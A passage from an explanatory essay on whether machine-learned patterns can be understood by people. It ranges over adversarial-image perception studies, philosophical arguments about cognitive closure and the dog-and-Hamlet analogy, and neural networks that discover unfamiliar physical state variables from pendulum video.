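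People made more mistakes with the adversarial versions than with the flipped ones. In another part of the experiment, neither answer was right. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane altered so that a network would classify it as a dog. People chose "dog" more than half the time, so the alteration had done more than make the picture harder to see.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points. The numbers of participants match, so this figure appears to come from the same experiment and isn't independent confirmation. In a version without a time limit, 50 other people misclassified 13.5 percent of the adversarial cat and dog images and 8.9 percent of the flipped ones. The researchers acknowledge that the alterations may cause some of the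 difference by covering important parts of the picture.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. They showed people images that networks had misclassified, with no time limit, and in most of the experiments asked them to guess the network's label. One experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had labeled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Given the network's label and one other, people picked the network's label 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. When the choice was between the network's two top-ranked labels, people tended to choose the first-ranked label for 71 percent of the images.

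Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a dog in a cloud. People know that a cloud can look like a dog without being one, but the network has to assign a label and has no way to mark something as merely dog-like.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much people and networks agree. It reports five experiments that varied the images and the available answers. Agreement fell almost to chance when the experiments controlled for these choices. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. In any case, Zhou and Firestone's results reveal little about the faint patterns in the Ilyas experiment, because most of their images had visible patterns or patches, and they doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda.

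Veerabadran and colleagues showed about 390 people two altered versions of the same picture, side by side and with no time limit. For example, one version of a picture of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards another class, and people had to say which looked more like a cat. The most that any colour value could change was between 2 and 16 levels, depending on the picture. Averaged across these limits, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 56 percent of the time. When the question changed to the other class, their choices changed too, so they weren't just picking the clearer picture.

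With the smallest alterations, people's answers matched the networks' on 52 percent of trials, while the answers of a network not used to make the images matched on 85.3 percent. Assuming that missing the pattern leads to a guess that is right half the time, people detected the pattern in about 4 percent of trials and the network in about 71 percent.

Even this faint sensitivity may depend partly on ordinary visual cues. In another experiment, people responded more to alterations generated using a type of network that relies more on shape, and those alterations tended to follow the edges of objects. People may be detecting slight changes to outlines, while the network also uses patterns that they miss entirely.

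### Newer models

Networks that combine vision with language still have this weakness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack on the image-processing part of such a network and concludes that current models remain vulnerable. *T-VSS* (2026), summarising earlier studies, also calls these models highly vulnerable, even though they can handle tasks they were not specifically trained for.

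These findings don't show what the newer models are responding to. An image might fool them through useful but invisible features, interference between features, or an ordinary flaw. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. It compared CLIP, a widely used network that matches pictures with text, with versions trained to resist adversarial images. The resistant versions usually did worse on difficult images that weren't adversarial. We would expect this if the extra training had removed useful features, but the training may also have damaged the network in other ways.

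### Signal, noise or artefact

People arguing over the Ilyas experiment often assume that a pattern is either real information or random noise. Buckner adds a third category, artefacts, regular patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. Someone who doesn't know about this effect will wrongly conclude that the horn itself has changed, but weather forecasters use the same effect in radio waves to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

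Buckner also gives the example of heart traces. A common mathematical technique represents a signal as a sum of smooth waves, and the sum overshoots wherever the signal jumps suddenly. The overshoot shows when the jump happened but gives the wrong height, so it could help someone timing heartbeats but seriously mislead someone who needs the voltage to set a pacemaker.

Non-robust features may be useful in the same limited way. Buckner argues that scientists need a theory of how these features arise before deciding which to trust. He recommends classifying them, finding out which network designs produce which kinds, and checking whether very different methods detect the same ones. Li and colleagues' experiment resembled the last of these checks, and non-robust features did badly in it. But all the methods learned from the same photographs, so even complete agreement could not have ruled out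 that the features were artefacts of those photographs.

The main Ilyas results have the same limitation, because the training and test photographs came from the same collections. Suppose most of the ship pictures in a collection came from one website, whose software compressed them in a particular way. A network could use the traces of compression to recognise ships throughout the test set, but fail on a photograph from someone's phone, because it had learned a real regularity in the collection and nothing about ships. It is hard to tell from CIFAR-10 alone whether its patterns are of this kind. Researchers would need photographs that other people had gathered with different cameras and software, or an account of what produces the patterns.

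## Explaining Shakespeare to a dog: the argument from animal minds

New photographs could show whether a network's pattern is real, but not whether people could ever understand it. One popular reason to doubt that they could is a comparison with dogs. Nobody can explain *Hamlet* to a dog, and a machine might one day be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of dogs. Some of its discoveries might then mean as little to us as the play does to a dog.

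It is unclear who first used Shakespeare in this comparison, but there are many similar ones. In 1895 the philosopher William James described a terrier that bites a boy, whose father then demands damages. The dog can watch the negotiation and the payment without suspecting that they have anything to do with it. James, who was defending religious faith, thought people might be in the same position within some larger world.

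Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used a goldfish instead of a dog. He popularised the idea of a technological singularity, a point after which machines more intelligent than people drive events. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes a passage in which Vinge imagines bringing Mark Twain forward to 1997. Twain would understand the modern world after a day or two of explanation, but a goldfish would remain "permanently clueless". The goldfish is also in a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published under the same title, while Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* uses a flatworm and an opera. *We need a better word than "Singularity"* uses our ancestors before they had language, who couldn't have understood poetry however long anyone explained it.

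Twain is the useful part of Vinge's example, because he lacks only information. The argument needs an inability that no explanation can repair.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people whose purpose is to serve ants. In one story, the people get such satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants can't object because they can't form the idea of an anteater farm. In another, a fungus is killing the ants. The people understand infectious disease, but they can tell the ants only where food and predators are. In a third, the people steer infected ants away from the colony, which helps for a while. The ants don't know why it helps, just as a patient can benefit from a risk score that nobody can explain.

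Conitzer admits the comparison is strained, since ants and people both evolved, while people build AI. He uses it because, as with Hamming's unthinkable thoughts, nobody can give a direct example.

### The argument in six steps

Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A dog can't form the concepts it would need to understand *Hamlet*.
2. The cause is the way a dog's brain works, so more explaining wouldn't help.
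3. Human brains also evolved, and also work in a particular way.
4. So there may be truths that people can't form the concepts to understand.
5. A machine could form some of those concepts.
6. So a machine could discover things that nobody could explain to people.

Few people would dispute the argument's premise about dogs, but its conclusion is only about what may be possible. Like Hamming's argument, it doesn't show that any particular finding is beyond us, and it gives no reason to think that any current machine has concepts of this kind.

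### Cognitive closure

The best-known philosophical version of the argument comes from McGinn. *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Closure is relative to the type of mind, so a monkey may grasp properties that a rat can't, and we may grasp properties that a monkey can't, such as being an electron. Closure doesn't make a property less real, since electrons existed long before anyone could think about them.

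A mind can notice a problem even if it could never understand the answer. The philosopher David Hume held that every idea is a copy of something experienced. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but he imagines a mind that works this way. The physical world would always puzzle such a mind. It could watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of a molecule, because it had never perceived one.

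McGinn believes that people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He considers the long history of failed attempts to answer the question suggestive but not conclusive. He relies more on his view that neither introspection nor observation of the brain could supply the missing concept.

He credits the general idea to Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they aren't. His reasoning draws on how children learn language. Their brains are ready for languages of a certain kind, which makes human languages easy to learn but prevents children from learning other possible languages in the same way. Fodor calls the general condition of having such limits epistemic boundedness.

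Chomsky's example is better than a simple comparison with animals because it explains why an ability should bring a limit with it. But the example concerns only one faculty, and a limit on one way of learning needn't limit the whole mind. People also learn computer languages and formal logic, which no child picks up by listening.

### The monkey isn't baffled

Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, accepted that some things might always defy human understanding, but he wasn't persuaded by the example of the monkey. A monkey can't understand the questions about electrons, let alone the answers, and it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People, by contrast, understand the questions about consciousness quite well. Dennett argued that, to make his case, McGinn would need an example of a creature that definitely understands a question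 but definitely can't understand the answer.

McGinn's paper does suggest a candidate. He observes that children often appreciate a problem but cannot, at least for a while, formulate its solution. A five-year-old can ask why the sky is blue but be unable to follow an account of how air scatters light. This shows that asking a question and understanding its answer can take different abilities, though the child will outgrow the inability and Dennett asked for a permanent one.

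The philosopher Uriah Kriegel, quoted in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016), made the stronger claim that anyone who understands a question necessarily understands its possible answers. This is plausible for "Is this a man's eye?", which has two possible answers, but much less so for "How does the network tell?", because someone can ask that without having any list of answers in mind.

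Dennett's other reply was that people don't think with their brains alone. An unaided brain probably can't grasp long division, let alone calculus or photosynthesis, but people can do part of the work with pencil and paper. He counted language as the first and greatest of these aids. He pointed out that Chomsky and Fodor both say people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, and asked why those wouldn't include the ones that state the solution to the problem of consciousness.

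The point about tools is a good answer to anyone who tries to infer our limits from the brain alone, but it is uncertain how far it applies. A tool helps only a mind that can already use it. A pencil is useless to a dog, and there may be tools that people couldn't use.

The argument from sentences is weaker. A student can follow the grammar of every sentence in an advanced mathematics book and still not understand the book, because each term depends on a definition that depends on other definitions. Demircioglu quotes a later version in which Dennett imagines a library of all possible books. One of them must be the best account of free will in under 500 pages of short English sentences, but it might still be a poor account.

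### Questions nobody can ask

Demircioglu defends the comparison with animals by distinguishing two ways a mind can be closed to a property. The closure is linguistic if the mind can't grasp the property because it can't understand questions about it, and non-linguistic if the cause is something else. Demircioglu notes that Dennett himself wrote that a chimpanzee may readily grasp what is inaccessible to a dog. Neither animal puts questions into words, so an inability to understand questions doesn't explain why the chimpanzee does better. Some other mind may likewise grasp things we can't, and our ability to ask questions wouldn't change that.

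This rescues the argument but leaves it with a modest conclusion. Demircioglu compares the argument to one by the philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they are lit by the sun and have moons. Reid's analogy gave people a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it didn't show that such life exists.

McGinn later questioned whether people are as good at asking questions as Dennett assumed. *Interrogative Closure* suggests that an animal might wonder what the sun is but be unable to ask what explains its movements. People may have similar gaps. At the extreme, a mind can't ask a question at all, but in more moderate cases it can ask only a clumsy version of the right question, like a child who wants to know why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday. McGinn thinks we are in the moderate position about consciousness. When we ask how the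 mind "depends on" the brain, we borrow a phrase we use for buildings and weather, and it may not fit.

If he is right, the monkey's calm is weak evidence. A mind that can't ask a question won't be puzzled by it, so, like the monkey, we may be untroubled by many things because we can't ask about them. But this also makes the idea nearly impossible to test, as McGinn acknowledges, because nobody could compare our clumsy question with the correct one.

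Machine discoveries are easier to handle in one respect, because people can tell from a successful prediction that there is something to explain, even if they would never have noticed it themselves. Ophthalmologists hadn't been asking how to tell a man's retina from a woman's until a network did it. Their next question may still be badly framed. "Which feature is it using?" assumes one feature, or a few. If the network is adding up 80 faint differences, that question has no good answer, but people can find that out and ask a better one.

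### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". One is having an accurate account of something in the world. The other is finding that a theory makes intuitive sense, which is possible even if the theory is false. Many people have understood Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, in which the sun goes round the Earth.

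There are therefore two kinds of closure. A mind is representationally closed to something if it could never, even in principle, produce the true theory of it. It is psychologically closed if it could never intuitively grasp the true theory. Vlerick and Boudry exclude limits that would apply to any mind in our location, such as the inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, because these aren't cognitive limits. They also exclude questions that remain unanswered only for lack of time or money.

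The two kinds of closure allow four situations:

| Is the true theory within reach? | Does a theory make intuitive sense? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the true one | The heart as a pump |
| No | No, and the true one wouldn't if someone supplied it | A dog and electrons |
| No | Yes, but a false one | A people who could never get beyond Ptolemy |
| Yes | No | Quantum superposition |

Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn overlooks the last of these. In quantum mechanics, roughly speaking, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find that intuitive, but physicists have an equation that accurately describes how such particles behave. McGinn's evidence about consciousness is that every explanation leaves us bewildered. At most, that shows we would find the true theory bewildering too. It doesn't follow that scientists could never write it down.

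Bewilderment can also wear off. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that it was once just as hard to believe that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space.

This is a strong objection to McGinn, but the worry about machines remains. Someone with an accurate printout of every weight in the retinal network could, with enough patience, use it to classify new photographs. Does this person have the true theory of how men's and women's eyes differ, and lack only the intuition?

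Vlerick and Boudry say that understanding the world takes a connected set of ideas that bear on the relevant facts. By that standard, physicists understand quantum mechanics. They can apply the theory to an atom nobody has studied, say why a calculation must be wrong, and use the theory to explain chemical bonds. The owner of the printout can only calculate with it. A person can understand something without feeling that they do, but having a rule that works isn't enough.

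### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that any mind could be as far above ours as ours is above a dog's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people universal explainers, by analogy with universal computers. A pocket calculator can do only the few operations its makers built in, but a universal computer, even an old and very slow one, can run any program that any other computer can run if it has enough memory and time.

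Deutsch thinks that people crossed a similar threshold in their ability to explain things. The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that computers can supply any memory or speed we lack, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that we lack something else, Deutsch regards the claim as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

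Vinge (1993) would disagree. In *Technological Singularity*, he separates "weak superhumanity", which is a mind like ours running faster, from a "strong" kind that differs more deeply. To illustrate, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't. Deutsch can accept this, because he thinks dogs never crossed the threshold. He and Vinge disagree about whether there is another threshold above us, and the example can't settle that because it is only about dogs.

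The comparison to computers has a more serious problem. A person with a pencil can carry out any program step by step without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for shuffling symbols, without understanding a word of the language.

The small digit-reading network described earlier has some 80,000 weights. To classify one image by hand, a person would have to do about 80,000 multiplications and keep running totals. At ten seconds each, this would take around 222 hours, or four weeks of eight-hour days with no weekends. The result would be ten numbers, one for each digit, with the largest marking the network's answer, perhaps an 8. A person who hadn't been told what the numbers were for wouldn't know that the task had been to read a digit.

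The blog post *Can something be literally impossible to understand?* makes the same objection to mathematics and logic in general. They may let us define and manipulate ideas we find incomprehensible, but this doesn't mean we understand those ideas.

A defender of Deutsch could say that the person and the paper together understand what the person alone doesn't. That seems to concede the point, because the question was whether everything could be explained to a person. A better defence is that calculation often comes before understanding. Cardano multiplied square roots of negative numbers long before anyone was comfortable with them, and children often learn long division before they see why it works. The children come to understand it because long division has a short explanation. If a network's calculation has no short explanation, the obstacle is length, which would trouble any mind with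 limited memory, however good its concepts.

Universality also has to account for differences in what people understand. If every human being is a universal explainer, these differences must come from people's knowledge, their interests and the time they have had to learn. The spread of literacy offers some support. About one adult in eight worldwide could read and write in 1820, and about seven in eight can now, so it would have been wrong in 1820 to take most people's illiteracy as a sign of limited brains.

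But some people with intellectual disabilities never learn to read, despite years of skilled teaching. Either they are universal explainers who need more time than anyone has, or some humans fall below the threshold. The first answer makes the theory very hard to test, because no failure to learn could count against it. The second is odd but not absurd. A few added instructions can turn a calculator into a universal computer, so a small difference between brains might in principle have a very large effect. The second answer would also mean that being human doesn't guarantee that someone can understand everything.

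"Enough time" matters in practice, too. If an idea would take 500 years to learn, nobody will learn it, even if it is learnable in principle. Conitzer considers a mild version of this problem, in which a superintelligent machine understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could just barely understand one after a lifetime's study. People could then still follow its reasoning with a lot of effort and help, each in a different field. Conitzer doubts that progress would stop there, because humans appeared so recently that he finds it hard to believe they are already near the limit of what is possible. He also mentions that after a century there is still no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics. His point about how recently humans appeared is reasonable. The quantum physics example shows only that people can lack an intuitive understanding of a theory, and people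 still discovered this one and use it every day.

People themselves may also change. Vinge recalled telling the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1982 that the future would become unintelligible. Moravec agreed about the machines, but said he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to find everything quite clear. Conitzer sets such enhancement aside. It does change the question, since making a dog clever enough to enjoy *Hamlet* would not show that the play can be explained to an ordinary dog.

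### Calculus for a cat

Some scientists accept the comparison with animals and think we should stop worrying about it. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) argues that we want to understand machines in human terms because we have an inflated idea of our own importance. He writes that nobody expects us to teach calculus to a cat, so we shouldn't expect machines to explain things to us.

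Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supports this partly with numbers. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between cells), a cat's has about 10 trillion, and a honeybee's has about 1 billion. PaLM, a Google language model of the time, had 540 billion parameters, or weights. Schwartz roughly estimated that such models were growing about tenfold a year, so he expected them to match the human figure within a few years and pass it by the end of the decade.

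His own figures show why this is a poor measure of understanding. The cat has more than 18 times as many synapses as PaLM had parameters. Yet Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific text, could answer many college-level science questions, which no cat can do. So something other than the number of connections must keep a cat from learning calculus.

The numbers rest on an assumption that minds form a single ladder, with insects near the bottom, people higher up and machines soon to pass them. The writer Kevin Kelly disputes this, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He also says that humans don't have general-purpose minds, which would count against Deutsch as well. Kelly is surely right about the many dimensions, since a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but understands nothing. But one mind could still be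 ahead of another on every dimension that matters for a given subject, as people are ahead of cats in calculus.

Schwartz has a better argument from his own field. Physicists train networks to recognise unstable particles from the debris they leave behind, and these networks significantly outperform traditional methods. Researchers then look for a few simple quantities that could do the same job. Schwartz says that the machine always does better than those quantities, and that its power comes entirely from the extra margin. His argument is close to Weinberger's view that models are accurate because they don't simplify. Schwartz expects the margin to grow, and physicists can check that prediction case by case.

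He adds that people value certain ideas because they suit human minds. Physicists love symmetries, for example, because they let us master a small part of a theory and then generalise. Good notation helps in a similar way. A machine may need neither, and may use more powerful concepts that we could never understand.

In the same issue of the journal, Mario Krenn and colleagues argue that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a person. This resembles a saying often attributed to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, that you don't understand a scientific idea unless you can explain it to a child. Schwartz replies that, on the scale of evolution, a child and a Nobel laureate have identical abilities, so being able to explain an idea to a child is little evidence that it can be explained across a much wider gap.

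That is a fair reply to the saying, but it shows only that a failure to explain wouldn't prove that the machine lacked understanding. Scientists would still want the explanation, because they need to know when a prediction will fail and whether it depends on a quirk of the data, as with the collarbones in X-rays. Schwartz also says that he can't wait to read research papers written by AI. A paper is an explanation for readers, and Minerva already wrote out its answers in words and equations, whereas people have never written anything for cats.

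### A scene from *Hamlet*

To ask whether people might have a similar trouble with machines to the one a dog has with *Hamlet*, it helps to see what the dog lacks in one scene. Claudius has secretly murdered his brother, the king of Denmark, and married the widow. Hamlet, the dead king's son, suspects him, so he has some travelling actors perform a play about a similar murder while he watches his uncle's face. Claudius breaks off the performance and leaves.

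To follow this, an audience needs language, and dogs have some of the abilities it requires. Unravel's *Tell me where is fancy bred* describes a dog called Chaser who learned the names of over a thousand toys and could fetch any of them from another room, so she could connect a word with an object she couldn't see. But the audience must also understand sentences that contain other sentences, such as "Hamlet thinks that Claudius killed the king". Linguists call this embedding recursion, and some think it may be crucial for remembering the past and imagining the future. Dogs have shown no sign of using recursion with words.

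The audience also has to understand fiction, and here there are two layers of it, because actors are playing people who watch other actors. Dogs play at fighting and seem to know that a playful bite isn't an attack, which may be distantly related to pretending. Understanding that a fictional murder in the play within the play represents another fictional murder requires much more than that.

Most of the tension in *Hamlet* comes from beliefs about beliefs. Hamlet hopes Claudius will believe the play is harmless entertainment until it is too late, and we have to keep track of this and of what each of them doesn't know. Dogs pay close attention to where people are looking, but that is much simpler than working out what one person believes about another's beliefs.

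Finally, the scene depends on customs such as kingship, marriage and revenge, but people who lack these particular customs can still follow much of the story. In the 1960s the anthropologist Laura Bohannan described telling *Hamlet* to Tiv elders in West Africa. They thought Claudius was right to marry his brother's widow promptly, and they decided that the ghost must be an omen sent by a witch. Shakespeare would have thought they misunderstood the play in places, but they argued about the plot and corrected the storyteller, which puts them in Mark Twain's position rather than the goldfish's.

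If a person takes the dog's place and a language model takes the teacher's, the two share a vast vocabulary and a grammar that allows any amount of embedding, because the model learned from text that people wrote. Both can deal with fiction and with talk about other people's beliefs. A machine might keep track of twenty levels of who thinks what about whom, while most people get lost after about five, but people know what a level is and could draw a diagram. People have everything the dog lacks for understanding the scene, so the dog's failure gives little reason to expect that people would fail to understand a machine.

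This list could still be missing something. A dog trying to work out what people have and dogs lack could hardly come up with fiction, and we might be just as unable to name something a machine had and we lacked. That possibility is the reason for the proposed term xeno-representation, which means a distinction that a model uses but people have no adequate concept for.

Shared words don't guarantee shared concepts, either. A language model could give a clear and fluent explanation that had little to do with how it reached its answer. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, warns that people naturally assume that something that talks like a person has a mental model of the world like a person's. He says that researchers haven't agreed on what it would mean for a machine to understand something.

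The networks that read retinas and X-rays learned from pictures and labels, and can't talk. They don't fit the story about the dog well, because in that story the teacher understands *Hamlet* and the pupil can't, while the retinal network has no teacher to explain it. Nobody has yet offered a full explanation of how it tells men's eyes from women's, so nobody knows whether people would understand one. A language model that tried to explain the network would have to study it from the outside, as the ophthalmologists did.

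## Physics in unfamiliar variables: pendulums, cells and detectors

A simple physical system such as a pendulum is an easier test than the retinal network, because people have understood pendulums for centuries. Researchers can train a network on video of a pendulum and check whether the network describes the motion with the same variables people use.

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues at Columbia University looked for the state variables of physical systems. A system's state variables are the smallest set of quantities that determines what it will do next. A pendulum has two, the angle of the arm and its angular velocity, which is how fast the angle is changing. The angle alone isn't enough, because an arm hanging straight down could be at rest or at the fastest point of a swing. A double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs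 from the end of the first, has four state variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm.

The researchers gave the network only video, with no list of variables. They wanted to know whether it could show that describing a double pendulum takes four variables, and which four it would use.

### From video to four numbers

Each frame had 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 49,152 numbers. The researchers trained a network to take two successive frames, which together show speed as well as position, and predict the next two. All the information had to pass through a narrow middle layer, called a bottleneck. If the predictions were good, the numbers in the bottleneck had to contain the information needed to predict the motion.

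To count the variables, Chen and colleagues left 64 numbers in the bottleneck and estimated how many independent variables those numbers contained. They had found that if they kept narrowing the bottleneck instead, the predictions failed much too early to give the right count, because a network with such a narrow bottleneck is difficult to train.

Each moment of video gives one set of 64 numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. If only one thing about the system could vary, the points would lie along a curve, and looking twice as far from any point would take in about twice as many neighbours. If two things could vary, the points would form a surface, and looking twice as far would take in four times as many. In general, for a small distance r and a system with d variables,

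number of neighbours within r ∝ rᵈ

With four variables, doubling the distance includes 16 times as many neighbours. After estimating d, the researchers trained another network to compress the 64 numbers into d numbers and rebuild the 64 from them. Those d numbers were the machine's state variables.

For the double pendulum, Columbia Engineering (2022) gives the estimate as 4.7; the true value is four. "We thought this answer was close enough," said Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory. The nearest whole number is five, but Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, a rule that already relies on some knowledge of physics. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, later compared the method with their own improved version, whose estimates tended to be closer to the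 true number where physicists know it.

The team also filmed systems for which nobody knows the right number of variables. The program returned eight each for a lava lamp and an air dancer (the flailing inflatable figure seen outside car dealerships), and 24 for a fire.

The four pendulum variables were good for prediction. To look further ahead, the researchers used each prediction as the starting point for the next. Predictions that passed through only four variables stayed recognisable for longest, while those that used 64 or more soon became blurred or showed only an empty background. With four variables, an error can put the pendulum in the wrong position, but it can't easily produce an image of something other than a pendulum.

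Two of the four numbers loosely matched the angles of the arms. Boyuan Chen, who led the work, said the team had compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but "nothing seemed to match perfectly". Lipson said he had always wondered whether intelligent aliens would have discovered "the same physics laws as we have". Each time the team restarted the program, it produced a different set of variables, though always the same number of them. Columbia Engineering concluded that there are alternative ways to describe the universe, and that ours may not be perfect.

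### Scrambling a pendulum

Different variables at each restart are what we should expect, even if there is nothing strange about the physics. A simple pendulum is enough to show why. Take one just under a metre long, without friction, and call its angle θ (in radians) and its angular velocity ω (in radians per second). Its motion follows two rules:

rate of change of θ = ω

rate of change of ω = −10 sin θ

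The first rule is just the definition of ω. The second describes gravity pulling the arm back towards the vertical, and the 10 is the strength of gravity divided by the length of the arm. Now replace θ and ω with two scrambled combinations:

u = θ + ω

v = ω + u³

Nobody would choose to measure these, but they lose no information, because anyone who has u and v can recover the originals. First ω = v − u³, and then θ = u − ω. In the new variables, the same two rules become:

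rate of change of u = v − u³ − 10 sin(u − v + u³)

rate of change of v = 3u²(v − u³) − 10(1 + 3u²) sin(u − v + u³)

Suppose the arm starts at an angle of 0.2 and an angular velocity of 0.5. Each pair of rules predicts where its own variables will be a thousandth of a second later:

| Variable | Now | 0.001 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.2000 | 0.2005 |
| ω | 0.5000 | 0.4980 |
| u | 0.7000 | 0.6985 |
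| v | 0.8430 | 0.8388 |

Converting the last two numbers back gives θ = 0.2005 and ω = 0.4980, exactly as before. Someone who had only used u and v could predict the pendulum just as well as we can.

They would find it much harder to see what makes the pendulum swing. In the familiar version, the pull depends only on the angle, and a longer arm changes just one number. In the scrambled version, each rate of change depends on both variables in a complicated way, and the effect of gravity appears in both rules. If a network is trained only to predict, nothing in its training favors the familiar pair. Infinitely many other pairs work, so it would be surprising if the network used θ and ω.

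Unfamiliar variables are therefore weak evidence of unfamiliar physics. Aliens who used u and v would have the same pendulum law as we do, and we could learn to translate it in a short lesson.

However, not every pair of quantities works. Kinetic and potential energy give the pendulum's speed and height, but not whether it is rising or falling, so they don't determine what happens next. Strictly speaking, they therefore can't replace angle and angular velocity, although Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suggest they could.

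The example also supports Lipson's reason for doing the research. He suspects that some phenomena look hopelessly complicated because scientists are using the wrong variables, and he points out that Newton needed the ideas of velocity and acceleration to state his laws. For someone who had learned physics in terms of u and v, discovering θ and ω would be a great advance. Biologists may be using the wrong variables now, and a machine might help them find better ones.

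Chen and colleagues had already made a rough translation for the double pendulum by training a small network to estimate the familiar quantities from the four new ones. Its estimates were off by about 10 degrees for each angle and by about 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two angular velocities. These errors are large, but a standard linear method of reducing the bottleneck to four numbers gave velocity errors about two to three times as large. So the new variables carry information about the velocities, although neither of the two mysterious ones is a velocity by itself, just as u is neither an angle nor a velocity. Because the translator was also a neural network, the researchers could convert one description into the other but had no formula they could read.

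### Asking for variables people can use

To reduce the scrambling of variables that can result from training for prediction alone, Zhang and colleagues added two requirements. The variables should follow simple laws, and they should change smoothly over time. The researchers trained a small network to predict how the variables would change, and penalised variables that jumped from frame to frame.

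The resulting variables were closer to human ones. For systems that physicists already understood, the team could also express what the network had learned in short formulas that used only sines, addition, subtraction and multiplication. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) similarly reports that, without extra constraints, a system's states formed a "highly disorganized" picture, and that requiring smoothness made it more orderly. Much of the strangeness in the original experiment evidently came from the requirements the researchers had set.

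A network can also learn familiar variables with little guidance. Boge and de Regt describe one with a narrow bottleneck that learned to predict the positions of the sun and planets as seen from the Earth. Its bottleneck held the planets' angles as seen from the sun, roughly the change of variables Copernicus made.

Boge and de Regt's example from particle physics is less reassuring. A network had learned to pick out collisions that produced a new particle. When researchers adjusted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished these collisions from others, the network began to fail. It had evidently been computing the mass, although it had not been given it. But Boge and de Regt point out that the adjustment changed other measurements only slightly, so someone without the concept of mass might not have noticed what had been removed. Researchers can therefore use tests like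 this to find a concept in a network only if they already have that concept.

The fire is the hardest case for the same reason. "We don't have names for them," Lipson says of the fire's variables in Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*. "They're like the flaminess of the flame." Smoother variables might be easier to study, but there is no accepted list to compare them with. They could be new concepts that scientists will one day teach, or just another u and v.

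### A formula nobody could explain

Before the video experiment, Lipson had worked on a program whose results were easy to read. *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) describes this program, later known as Eureqa, which searches for equations instead of adjusting weights. The researchers tracked a double pendulum with cameras and gave the program the angles and angular velocities, so it didn't have to find its own variables. It built random formulas from these variables, constants, arithmetic, sines and cosines, then repeatedly kept the ones that fitted best and recombined and altered them.

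The aim was to find a quantity that stays constant as the system moves. Many formulas do that for uninteresting reasons. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 whatever the pendulum does. According to Science News' *Software Scientist*, Lipson tells a story about an early round in which the program returned 42. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each formula on whether it predicted how fast one variable would change relative to another.

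After 30 to 40 hours of computing, the program produced about ten formulas of different lengths. The researchers chose among them by hand, looking for the length at which accuracy suddenly jumped. The formula of that length was the correct law for the total energy of the double pendulum.

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program used no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disagreed in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*. They proved that the published scoring rule for systems like the double pendulum gives every formula the same score, so it couldn't have guided a search. They then worked out which rule the program had probably used, and found that this rule had consequences of the known laws of motion built into it. *Science* rejected their comment. If they were right, the formula for the energy is still correct, but the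 result is less surprising. People had supplied the variables, the mathematical vocabulary and perhaps some of the physics, so it makes sense that people could read the answer.

The form of the program's equations depended on which functions it was allowed to use. When Schmidt and Lipson removed the cosine, it used the equivalent sin(θ + π/2). When they removed the sine as well, it approximated the energy of a simple pendulum with powers of θ. A physicist would recognise the first expression as a cosine at once, but might need a while to understand the second.

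Schmidt and Lipson acknowledged that correct formulas still leave scientists with the challenge of "giving words to their meaning". As one way to start, they simulated double pendulums with different masses and arm lengths, fitted the formula to each one and looked at how its constants changed. One constant was always 19.6 divided by the length of an arm. Since 19.6 is twice 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared, they could connect that part of the formula to gravity.

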